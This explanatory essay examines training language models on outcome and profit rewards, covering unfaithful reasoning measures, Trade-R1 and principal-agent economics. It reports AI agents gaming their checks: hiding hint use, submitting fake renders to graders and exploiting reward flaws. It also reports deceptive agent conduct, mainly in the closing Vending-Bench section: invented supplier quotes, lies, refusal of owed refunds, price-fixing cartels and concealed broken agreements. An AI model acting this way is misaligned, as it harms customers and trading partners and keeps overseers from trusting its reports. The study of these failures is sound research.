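There is a good argument that outcome rewards encourage sound reasoning on average. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common whenever sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. This is the same principle as the task-advantage ratio, applied to whole solutions.

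Suppose 40% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Those attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the unsound ones do so 30% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 36 sound and 18 unsound ones earn the reward, so training makes sound reasoning more common, but a third of the rewards go to unsound attempts. If unsound attempts also succeeded 90% of the time, because the model could guess or remember the answers, training wouldn't favour sound reasoning.

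Faulty reasoning is likely to produce some correct answers on multiple-choice questions. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that misread two facing south poles as a north and a south but still picked the right option in a question about magnets.

Wen and colleagues also compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RLVR. The original model matched the trained one on final answers when both had enough attempts. When a model judge also checked the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on two years of AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts each. Outcome training had therefore improved the reasoning, but the improvement didn't show in final-answer scores because the original model's lucky answers counted as correct.

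The improvement was incomplete. In the researchers' own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Similarly, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) in a Qwen model's correct solutions were wrong. An outcome reward would reinforce these steps along with the correct ones.

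### Steps that don't affect the answer

Sometimes a solution's final answer visibly doesn't follow from its written reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows a solution that derives x = −11 and then gives 10 as its final answer. Since 10 was correct, the solution would get the full reward under an outcome-based scheme.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images as well as text, then tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. A judge model checked whether each final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning.

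| | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome and ranking rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.0% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers with consistent reasoning | 47.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Correct answers with inconsistent reasoning | 1.7% | 6.2% | 1.2% |

With the outcome reward alone, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but accuracy backed by consistent reasoning rose by only 0.1. The second measure reached about 51% within the first 30 training steps and then fell, but overall accuracy did not show this decline. The ranking reward in the last column came from a judge that compared the correct solutions to each question and shifted reward towards the better-argued ones.

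Consistency is a weak test, because the judge didn't check whether the steps were right. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used a stricter measure, requiring reasoning to be both correct and consistent, and found that scores on this measure also often fell during outcome training of models that read images.

The drift didn't occur when Jia, Zhang and Jiang trained the same model on the text-only GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and correct answers with inconsistent reasoning became rarer. The two training sets differ in more than their images, so it's unclear which difference explains the result.

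Most reasoning steps that have no effect on a model's answer don't contradict it, so researchers have to test for them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) proposed two measures.

*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) tests whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the text off after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to its original answer. CIR is the average difference between these probabilities and the probability after the full text:

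CIR = (1/T) × [D(p₁, p) + D(p₂, p) + … + D(p_T, p)]

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *p*ₖ is the probability of the original answer after *k* tokens, and *p* is its probability after all *T* tokens. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A CIR near zero means the answer was effectively fixed before the model started to write.

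*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) tests whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks. They measured how much the model's reasoning affected its answer (CIR) and whether a verifier could determine the answer from the reasoning alone (SR). CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about as accurate. In the most extreme case, a Llama model's only reasoning on one puzzle was "reasoning process here",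 a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

Many of these tasks didn't need written reasoning, and the results were different on tasks that did. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, outcome training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) provides similar but weaker evidence about training. On its measure of how far answers depend on the written steps, a reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 91% in mathematics and a general-purpose model scored 4%, but the two models differ in other ways too.

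### Rewarding a model for using its reasoning

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model imitated a few worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 examples raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. The second remedy added CIR or SR to the outcome reward, which raised both measures and kept accuracy about the same.

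The second remedy did less well in a later test. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, added the CIR reward when training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle. On new examples of those puzzles, accuracy was 32.5%, close to the 34.5% from outcome rewards alone. On five kinds of puzzle the model hadn't trained on, accuracy was 34.2% with the CIR reward and 41.8% with outcome rewards alone. The reasoning's average length fell from 1,890 tokens to 316, and a smaller share of the steps contained useful information.

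The likely explanation is that cutting off the text removes information as well as interrupting the argument. A model can therefore score well with thin reasoning that leaves its answer uncertain until the end. CIR was a reasonable measure of idle reasoning until it became a training target, an example of Goodhart's law.

*CRoS* proposes shuffling the steps instead, which keeps the content but loses the order. If the original answer becomes much less likely, the model was probably following the argument. With this reward, accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles rose to 46.8%. But the model also became more likely to follow hints in the prompt and less likely to refuse questions when it should.

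### Reasons that misreport the choice

To test whether a model misreports its reasons, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor gives the answer as 32. They look at the cases where the model changes its answer to match, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In the *CRoS* experiments, the Gemma model mentioned the hint in 20.2% of such cases before training and 18.8% after outcome training. The drop is too small to show that outcome training made the model less likely to mention hints, but the training clearly didn't help. The shuffling reward raised the rate to 34.0%, so the model still failed to mention the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

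The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work in which outcome training at first made models more likely to mention such cues, but the improvement levelled off. When training led a model to exploit a flaw in its reward more often, the model did not become more likely to mention the flaw.

This fault is hard to fix by checking the written steps. A grader can confirm that each line of algebra follows from the last, but the lines won't show that the model took its answer from the hint. As Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022, most of a model's reasoning happens in its internal calculations, which the text may not represent.

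### When only the answer matters

Someone who will check every future answer can reasonably ignore all three faults. With a Sudoku grid or the factors of a number, for example, the user can discard any wrong results. Outcome training also takes much less human effort. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, people had to supply only a final answer of one to four tokens per question, while a written solution took hundreds.

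An answer that was checkable in training may not be checkable in use. People usually ask a model for an answer because they don't have it, so they may rely on the reasoning to decide whether to believe it. A student who reads that there are two days in a day will learn something false even though the total is right. An investor may want to know whether a model's stated reasons for picking a stock are its real ones. Developers who read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating also need to know this, and for them an explanation that played no part in producing the answer, or that misdescribes how the model reached it, is worse than an arithmetic slip.

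Sound steps can also make it easier to predict when a system is likely to be wrong. Uesato and colleagues let their models skip the 30% of problems where a reward model's confidence was lowest. This cut the process-trained model's error rate to about a fifth, but the outcome-trained model's only to a third.

Faulty methods may also fail on new problems. Suppose the model made the two sign errors in the equation out of habit, always subtracting the smaller number from the larger and ignoring a minus sign in front of x. These habits give the right answer to every equation of that form with a positive solution, so training only on such equations would reward them as much as correct algebra. But given 10 − 2x = 16, where x is −3, the model would answer 3.

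It's less clear how much faulty reasoning matters in practice. The shuffling reward improved accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles, which suggests that better reasoning carries over to new tasks. But when Uesato and colleagues tested their models on a different set of mathematics problems, they saw no noticeable pattern in the results by type of training. So the case for sound reasoning is stronger when people rely on the explanation than when they only want higher accuracy on new problems.

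Uesato and colleagues expected that outcome rewards would be less effective at encouraging sound steps outside mathematics, because bad conduct can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant might get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

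## Earnings as the only reward

Few jobs outside mathematics and programming come with an answer key, but almost every business keeps accounts. Developers could therefore let an agent run a shop or trade shares, and use the money it makes as the reward. The argument for doing this has three steps:

1. The balance is objective. Anyone who reads the bank statement gets the same number, whether or not they understand the business.
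2. Whatever judgement the work needs shows up in the balance. A manager who misreads customers or trusts the wrong supplier ends the year with less money.
3. So nobody has to grade the decisions along the way.

The blogger JonLuca makes this case for financial markets in *Markets as the ultimate RL environment*. Developers of a self-driving car have to decide how heavily to penalise driving close to a kerb compared with braking sharply, and the car drives badly if they choose wrong. A trading agent needs no such weighting, because the market puts a price on every decision. Language models can also argue convincingly for something false, and JonLuca expects money to correct this, because traders who act on false theories tend to lose money.

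*Environments for intelligence that adapts*, the website of E.env, a start-up that builds training tasks from market data, adds that, unlike benchmarks, markets don't become too easy over time. Successful trading makes a market more efficient, so the remaining opportunities are harder to find.

The argument is strongest where profit is the goal. An investment fund exists to earn returns, so a model has much less room to exploit a reward based on returns than one based on a handful of unit tests. As with any outcome reward, developers also don't have to define good judgement.

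### What a balance includes

Somebody has to decide which number to reward, even if everyone reads the same one from a bank statement. JonLuca describes the reward as "simply net present value, PnL, or Sharpe ratio", but these are three different rewards, and a trader can come first on one and last on another. Net present value is what all future income is worth today, which nobody can calculate without a forecast. PnL is profit and loss over a period. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above a safe interest rate by the standard deviation of returns, so it favours steady gains over erratic ones.

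The simulated shop raises the same problem. Say it ends the year with $9,000 in the bank but owes $2,500 to suppliers and $600 in refunds, which leaves $5,900. A customer is also threatening to sue over a faulty heater and has perhaps a 10% chance of winning $20,000. Deducting the expected cost of $2,000 leaves $3,900. A program can look up the debts and refunds, but the 10% is a judgement, and deducting the $2,000 based on it lowers the reward by more than a third.

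Even a single day's earnings can be measured in two ways. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to run a live iPhone app. Its balance fell from $350 to $250.50 and the app earned no new revenue, but the headline loss is $447. The two figures evidently count different things, and a reward program would have to use one of them.

Limited losses create a worse problem. A failed business can close with a balance of zero and leave its debts unpaid. For example, an agent with $1,000 might borrow another $9,000 and stake everything on a bet with a 45% chance of doubling the money. If it wins, it repays the loan and keeps $11,000. If it loses, its balance is zero and the lender loses $9,000.

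average closing balance = 0.45 × $11,000 + 0.55 × $0 = $4,950

average after the lender's loss = 0.45 × $11,000 − 0.55 × $9,000 = $0

Training on the balance would teach the policy to take this bet, even though it loses the original $1,000 on average. The developers can subtract unpaid loans once they notice the problem, but each such correction requires them to decide what the agent should be held responsible for. Money was appealing as a reward because it seemed to make those decisions unnecessary.

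### How much of the result is luck

Good judgement raises profit on average, but a single year's profit also depends on luck. One policy for running the shop might average $5,000 a year and another $5,500, each with a standard deviation of $2,000. If each runs the shop for one year and profits follow a bell curve, the better policy earns more only about 57% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of runs that it takes to tell them apart:

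runs per policy = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the policies were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of $2,000 and a difference of $500, each policy needs 2 × 7.84 × 16, or about 250 runs. Testing both policies in real shops would require 500 shops trading for a year. Detecting an advantage of $250 would take about 1,000 runs for each policy, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

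These amounts are realistic. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores models on the closing balance of a simulated vending business. The second- and third-place averages, each taken over five runs, differ by $245, and each has a margin of error of more than $1,000.

However, training doesn't require a significance test before every update. If luck is independent of what the agent does, it pushes the policy in random directions that cancel out over many episodes, as random verifier errors do, though this takes more computing. Developers with a simulator can also reduce the effect of luck by giving both policies the same customers and weather. If their results then have a correlation of 0.8, about 50 matched pairs of runs compare the policies as precisely as 250 separate runs of each.

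Replaying historical prices doesn't average out luck, because they record only one way events could have gone. If shipping shares doubled last year after an accident closed a canal, they double in every replay of that year. The accident adds the same error to the reward each time, so more episodes make the policy more likely to buy shipping shares.

### Delay and the missing restart

Dwarkesh Patel's list of tasks that developers can't rerun also includes a profitable day of trading. He concludes that models will have to learn such work from little experience, which current training does badly because it extracts so little from each attempt.

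Shorter episodes give more attempts but may end before good decisions produce earnings. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a December 2026 benchmark, scores models on the profit of real companies they invent and run. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three leading models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

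Andon Labs lists the results of individual businesses. The last column of the table below shows the advantages GRPO would assign if these eight businesses were attempts by a single policy.

| Business | Sales | Profit | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 | −0.24 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 | +0.06 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 | −2.49 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 | +0.27 |
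| Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 | +0.33 |
| Jolly Take | 0 | −$81 | +0.43 |
| Shack Atlas | 0 | −$30 | +0.78 |
| Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 | +0.86 |

The four businesses that sold nothing have an average advantage of +0.60, and the four that sold something average −0.60. Training on these figures would teach the policy not to try to sell anything. Businesses usually spend money before they earn any, and most of the income that spending might bring would come after the 77 hours measured here. Running each attempt for a year would be a fairer test, but it would take more than 100 times as long.

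The benchmark uses rules as well as profit to control how the models behave. The rules forbid cold outreach and require easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. A business could break all three and still show a good profit after 77 hours.

A simulator solves the problem of time, but it doesn't behave exactly like the market. JonLuca notes that if an agent finds a flaw in a simulated market, the flaw stays there until a programmer removes it. In a real market, an agent that finds shares selling for less on one exchange than on another closes the gap by trading on it. Price histories have the same weakness as simulators, since yesterday's recorded price doesn't rise when an agent buys a million shares. A policy can therefore earn large rewards from trades that would be impossible at that size. JonLuca sees the real market's changes as a reason to train there, because they expose overfitting.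 I think that is a good reason to test policies in real markets, but a policy trained there may learn a strategy just as it stops working.

### When a second signal is worth having

Economists have studied a similar problem in setting managers' pay. An owner sees the profit but not how hard the manager worked, and profit depends partly on luck. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström asked when the owner should make pay depend on something besides profit. The answer, now called the *informativeness principle*, is that a further signal has value whenever it adds information about what the manager did, beyond what the profit already reveals. Let *x* be the profit, *y* the other signal and *a* the manager's action. The signal is worthless if, for every action:

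P(y | x, a) = P(y | x)

This means that once the owner knows the profit, the probability of each value of the signal doesn't depend on what the manager did. A copy of the bank statement rounded to the nearest hundred dollars meets this condition, so it adds nothing. A signal that doesn't meet the condition can improve the contract even if it is noisy, provided that it costs nothing to collect and the owner gives it the right weight.

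The signal can be about something other than the manager, such as the weather. A weather report alone contains no information about an ice-cream seller's work, but a profit of $5,000 in a cold, wet summer suggests better work than the same profit in a heatwave. If weather accounts for half of the variance in the shop's profit, adjusting for it cuts the number of runs in the earlier example from about 250 to about 125.

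Trading rewards already use this idea. *Trading-R1* (2025), which describes a model that recommends whether to buy, hold or sell shares, subtracts the market's return from the share's return. *Towards Smarter Trading* (Li, 2026) compares two copies of a portfolio over five trading days, one that follows the model's plan and one left unchanged. GRPO also removes any luck shared by all the attempts in a group, because it subtracts the group's mean reward.

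An AI developer's position differs from that of Holmström's owner, though. Noise costs the owner money because a manager who dislikes risk demands extra pay for bearing it. A developer doesn't have to pay a policy for bearing risk, but needs more episodes to train it when the reward is noisy. The owner also can't see what the manager does, whereas the developer can read every action in the log but doesn't know which ones were good. The developer therefore learns nothing new from a record that the agent checked a supplier's references, but might learn something from an expert's opinion that the check was worthwhile.

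The principle also assumes that the owner knows how the signal depends on everything the manager can do. This assumption fails once a policy learns to raise the signal without working better, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

### What developers of trading models reward

Developers often reward much more than profit. *Trading-R1* rewards "hold" when a share's return stays close to the market's and penalises it when the gap is larger. It caps the reward for very large price moves, subtracts a cost for each trade, and sets the penalty for betting in the wrong direction with a separate multiplier. The designers had to choose the range in which "hold" is rewarded, the cap and the penalty.

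Li used five rewards. In the first stage of training, Li used four to teach the model to use the right format, write answers of suitable length, keep to the facts and follow trading rules. Li added profit in the second stage, with a weight of 0.60. The rewards for trade size are highest when a purchase uses between 5% and 15% of the account. JonLuca hoped markets would make this kind of reward design unnecessary. These choices show that some developers preferred not to rely on raw profit, though they don't prove that training on it must fail.

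A cleaner reward can also be less valid. *The Losing Winner* describes training a small Qwen model with RLVR to predict whether Bitcoin's next day would be bullish, bearish or roughly flat. Training made the model significantly more accurate, but it lost money as a trader. Accuracy counts every day equally, while profit depends on how far the price moves. An agent that gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 12% on the tenth is right 90% of the time and finishes about 4% down.

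### Training on returns alone

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, tested the argument for money more directly by making investment returns the whole reward. For each trading day, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters read a long digest of financial news and picked stocks in one of 15 investment styles, such as seeking dependable dividends or struggling companies with new managers. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of an index of Chinese shares. They trained the model with GRPO, comparing eight attempts at each prompt.

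The training data covered only Chinese shares, from July 2024 to June 2025. The researchers tested the model on the next four months, first on Chinese shares and then on American ones.

They also had a second language model score the policy's reasoning from 0 to 1. The score is the average of three checks:

- whether the news supports the reasoning
- whether the choice of stocks follows from the reasoning
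- whether the news supports the choice of stocks

The judge saw only the passages most relevant to the chosen stocks, because the full prompts averaged about 30,000 tokens.

| | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | none | 10.4% | none |
| Before training | 32.6% | 0.897 | 16.9% | 0.774 |
| Returns only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 12.6% | 0.659 |
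| Returns plus reasoning score | 39.4% | 0.956 | 11.4% | 0.758 |
| Returns gated by reasoning score | 37.8% | 0.974 | 15.3% | 0.777 |

Training on returns alone raised the return in the Chinese market by 5 points, but the reasoning score fell by half and the rate of invented claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. On the US market, the trained model earned 4.3 points less than the untrained one. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised which shares did well during the training year and had stopped using the news, though it still wrote justifications that appeared to rely on the news.

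That explanation fits the training data. A year contains only about two dozen separate ten-day periods, and all 15 investment styles faced the same prices, so whatever happened to rise that year was repeatedly profitable.

The fall in the reasoning score is good evidence of damage because the score wasn't part of the reward, so the policy couldn't earn more reward by manipulating it. But the score varied widely from case to case, and it measures whether the text fits the news, not whether the text caused the decision.

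### Gating returns by the quality of reasoning

Sun and colleagues then tried two ways of putting the reasoning score, *s*, into the reward. The simpler one adds it to the return *r*:

reward = r + 2s

The other one makes the size of the reward depend on the reasoning:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if the return is positive

reward = r × (2 − s) if the return is zero or negative

With this gate, a 4% gain receives a reward of 6 if the reasoning is fully supported and 2 if it has no support. A 4% loss receives −4 with full support and −8 with none. Better reasoning therefore improves the reward whether the stocks rise or fall.

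Multiplying the return by *s* wouldn't achieve this. A 4% loss would give a reward of −4 with perfect reasoning and 0 with worthless reasoning, so a policy that expected to lose money could raise its reward by writing nonsense. When Sun and colleagues tested this version, the average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones. With the gate, the scores were 0.975 and 0.966.

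Even with the gate, whether a reward is positive or negative still depends on luck. An unsupported guess that gains 1% gets a reward of 0.5, while a well-supported choice that loses 1% gets −1. If these were the only two attempts, GRPO would make the guess more likely and the well-supported choice less likely.

It may also encourage risk. If a stock is equally likely to rise or fall by *r*, its average return is zero, but with a perfect reasoning score the average reward is (1.5r − r) ÷ 2, or 0.25r, which grows with the size of the swings. On Chinese shares, the gated model had a slightly larger peak-to-trough fall than the model trained on returns alone, 12.0% against 10.9%. But the version that adds the reasoning score had almost the same fall as the gated model, even though its average reward doesn't grow with the swings in this way, so the formula may not be the cause.

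Sun and colleagues argue that the gate reduces the effect of luck because it halves the reward for an unsupported gain, which cuts the variance to a quarter. Their argument overstates the benefit when training uses GRPO. If all eight attempts are unsupported gains, halving every reward also halves the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The gate helps when the attempts in a group differ in how well the news supports them.

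### How far the Trade-R1 results go

The gated model kept its reasoning score high on Chinese shares without losing any of the extra return. The high score is partly unsurprising because training rewarded it. On the US market, its reasoning score was 0.777, practically the same as the untrained model's 0.774. The gate seems to have prevented damage to the model's reasoning about stocks more than it improved that reasoning.

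The US returns are weaker evidence still. The gated model returned 15.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points), more than the 12.6% (1.2) from training on returns alone but less than the 16.9% (4.0) from the model before any training. With five runs for each trained model, the gated model's differences from the other two could easily be chance. The runs also covered the same four months, so the standard deviations don't show how much returns vary between periods, and a different four months might have reversed the order.

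The results for larger models show how much the period matters. Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The small untrained Qwen model beat all three on Chinese shares and lost to all three on American ones, a reversal that differences in investing skill are unlikely to explain.

Good reasoning scores didn't reliably lead to good returns either. The model trained on the sum of return and reasoning had a reasoning score of 0.956 in China and the lowest US return of any model in the table. So the experiment supports the view that training on returns alone can ruin a model's reasoning, but gives much less support to the idea that repairing the reasoning makes it a better investor.

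The ranking also depends on the measure. All the models earned more than the Chinese index, but the index had the highest Sharpe ratio, 3.31, compared with 3.07 for the best model. An investor who cares about steady returns would have preferred a fund that tracked the index.

A sample output in *Trade-R1* shows why someone might still want to grade the reasoning. The model is asked for struggling companies with new managers, but there are none in the news it is given. It writes this repeatedly, then chooses companies with good recent earnings and assumes that those earnings are signs of a turnaround. If the shares rise, a reward based on the balance will reinforce that assumption.

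Grading is also difficult. When the judge read the full prompt instead of selected passages, the resulting policy had a Chinese return of only 26.5% and a reasoning score of 0.807. Sun and colleagues also stopped training at a fixed step and leave open whether a longer run would teach the policy to fool the judge.

### Pay for graded work

Some benchmarks report the dollars an AI model "earned" without measuring profit. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang et al., 2025) collects more than 1,400 freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. On a programming job, the model earns the original fee if its work passes tests that engineers wrote for the benchmark. On a management job, it earns the fee if it chooses the same proposal as the original hiring manager.

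earnings = fee for job 1 × verdict 1 + fee for job 2 × verdict 2 + …

Each job scores 1 or 0, depending on the tests or the manager's choice, and the fee determines how much that score counts. No customer has to turn up, prices don't change, and the result is available as soon as the tests finish, so the earnings are a much less noisy reward than a shop's profit. But they are only as valid as the tests, so calling them "earnings" doesn't strengthen the case for using money in place of a grader.

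Human graders for the Remote Labor Index compare each piece of work with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. The index contains 240 projects from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, worth more than $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

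The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, helped by a second agent that checked its work and sent it back for correction. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Claude Fable 5.2 was also one of the three models whose real businesses all lost money in Andon Labs' benchmark. The two results are compatible because a freelance client describes what they want in a brief, while the owner of a new business has to find out what people want, reach them and persuade them to pay. The models had only 77 hours to do this. Rapid progress on the index shows that models are getting better at work that people have specified and can judge, but it is weak evidence that profit would be a good training reward.

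Human grading is too slow and expensive for the millions of attempts in a large training run. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, tested whether AI graders could replace humans. The AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost 3 and Claude Opus 4.8's by about 2.5. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake rendered images, and a grader could detect this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape.

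## Dishonest strategies behind a good profit figure

Suppose two agents run the simulated shop for a year and each end with a recorded balance of $9,000. The first agent earned $4,000 and then edited the file that holds the balance. The second earned the full $9,000, partly by inventing rival quotes to push down its suppliers' prices and by ignoring customers who were owed refunds.

The first agent exploited an error in how its profit was measured, which an audit of its bank account would reveal. The second agent's profit was measured correctly and the money is all in its account, so no bug fix would change its reward. Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking covers both agents because it compares the reward with everything the designers want.

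Suppose a third agent also finishes with $9,000 but treats everyone honestly. It gets the same reward as the second agent, so training reinforces the second agent's invented quotes as much as the honest agent's careful ordering. If lying raises the balance on average, nothing in the reward discourages it.

### Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure

Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem for human workers in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them.

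A shop assistant might divide the day between selling, which the till records, and looking after customers, which nobody records. Both are equally tiring. If the shop pays a commission on sales, only selling brings in money, so even if the commission is small, the assistant will spend all day selling.

Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work for a flat salary. Suppose the assistant will work eight hours and split them evenly between selling and care if the owner asks. If the value to the owner is the hours of selling multiplied by the hours of care, the owner gets 4 × 4 = 16 under the salary. With a commission, the assistant might work ten hours but spend them all on selling, so the owner would get 10 × 0 = 0. The owner does better without the commission, even though the till measures sales perfectly. Most jobs are less extreme, but the same pressure exists wherever a worker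 has to divide limited time between tasks. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

The agent in the shop has an even stronger reason to neglect customers than the assistant, which just gets no reward for customer care. Every refund the agent gives reduces the balance, and therefore its reward.

A flat salary isn't available as a remedy either, because its equivalent in training is a constant reward, from which a policy learns nothing. The nearest substitute is to train only lightly on the balance, for instance with a strong penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and to rely on the habits the model already has. This works only if those habits are good, so it helps to know how existing models behave when asked to make money.

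### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on running businesses, built Vending-Bench 2 to test this kind of work. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that misses that payment more than ten days in a row goes out of business.

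In the simulation, some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, others close without warning, and some customers write in to demand refunds. Simulating a full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The prompt makes profit the agent's main goal and adds that the agent will be ["judged solely on your bank account balance"](#) at the end.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that threatens to shut down agents that earn too little.

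### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, set a record in the solo test with an average of about $8,018. The previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had made about $5,478, according to Inc. Some of Claude's methods were dishonest. Claude World, a blog that quotes Andon Labs' findings, says the model told one supplier that it bought from nobody else, though it had ordered from competitors, and got a 40% price cut. It placed only one more order with that supplier. It also invented competing quotes. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes, with savings of hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it organised its three rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

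Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found some price-fixing, though less than before, and no cases of the other deceptive tactics. Most of the losses had causes other than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its machine mostly empty. Honesty may explain part of why Opus 4.8 negotiated worse. Opus 4.7, which Andon Labs had found using deception, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

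Claude Fable 5 returned to some of the older tactics. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Part of the difference may be because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

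In its written reasoning during one run, Fable 5 first rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Elsewhere, it reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation.

In July 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

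TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 is its average from the solo test on Andon Labs' leaderboard, although the article attributes it to the competitive test.

GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds but was less fair to its competitors. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of TechCrunch's coverage, describes one episode. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty. Management sent the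 same noncommittal reply to every message and never intervened.

The September tests covered Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. None of the three colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times. But all three lied to suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

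| Model | Average balance, solo test | Conduct in the solo test and the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests, proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
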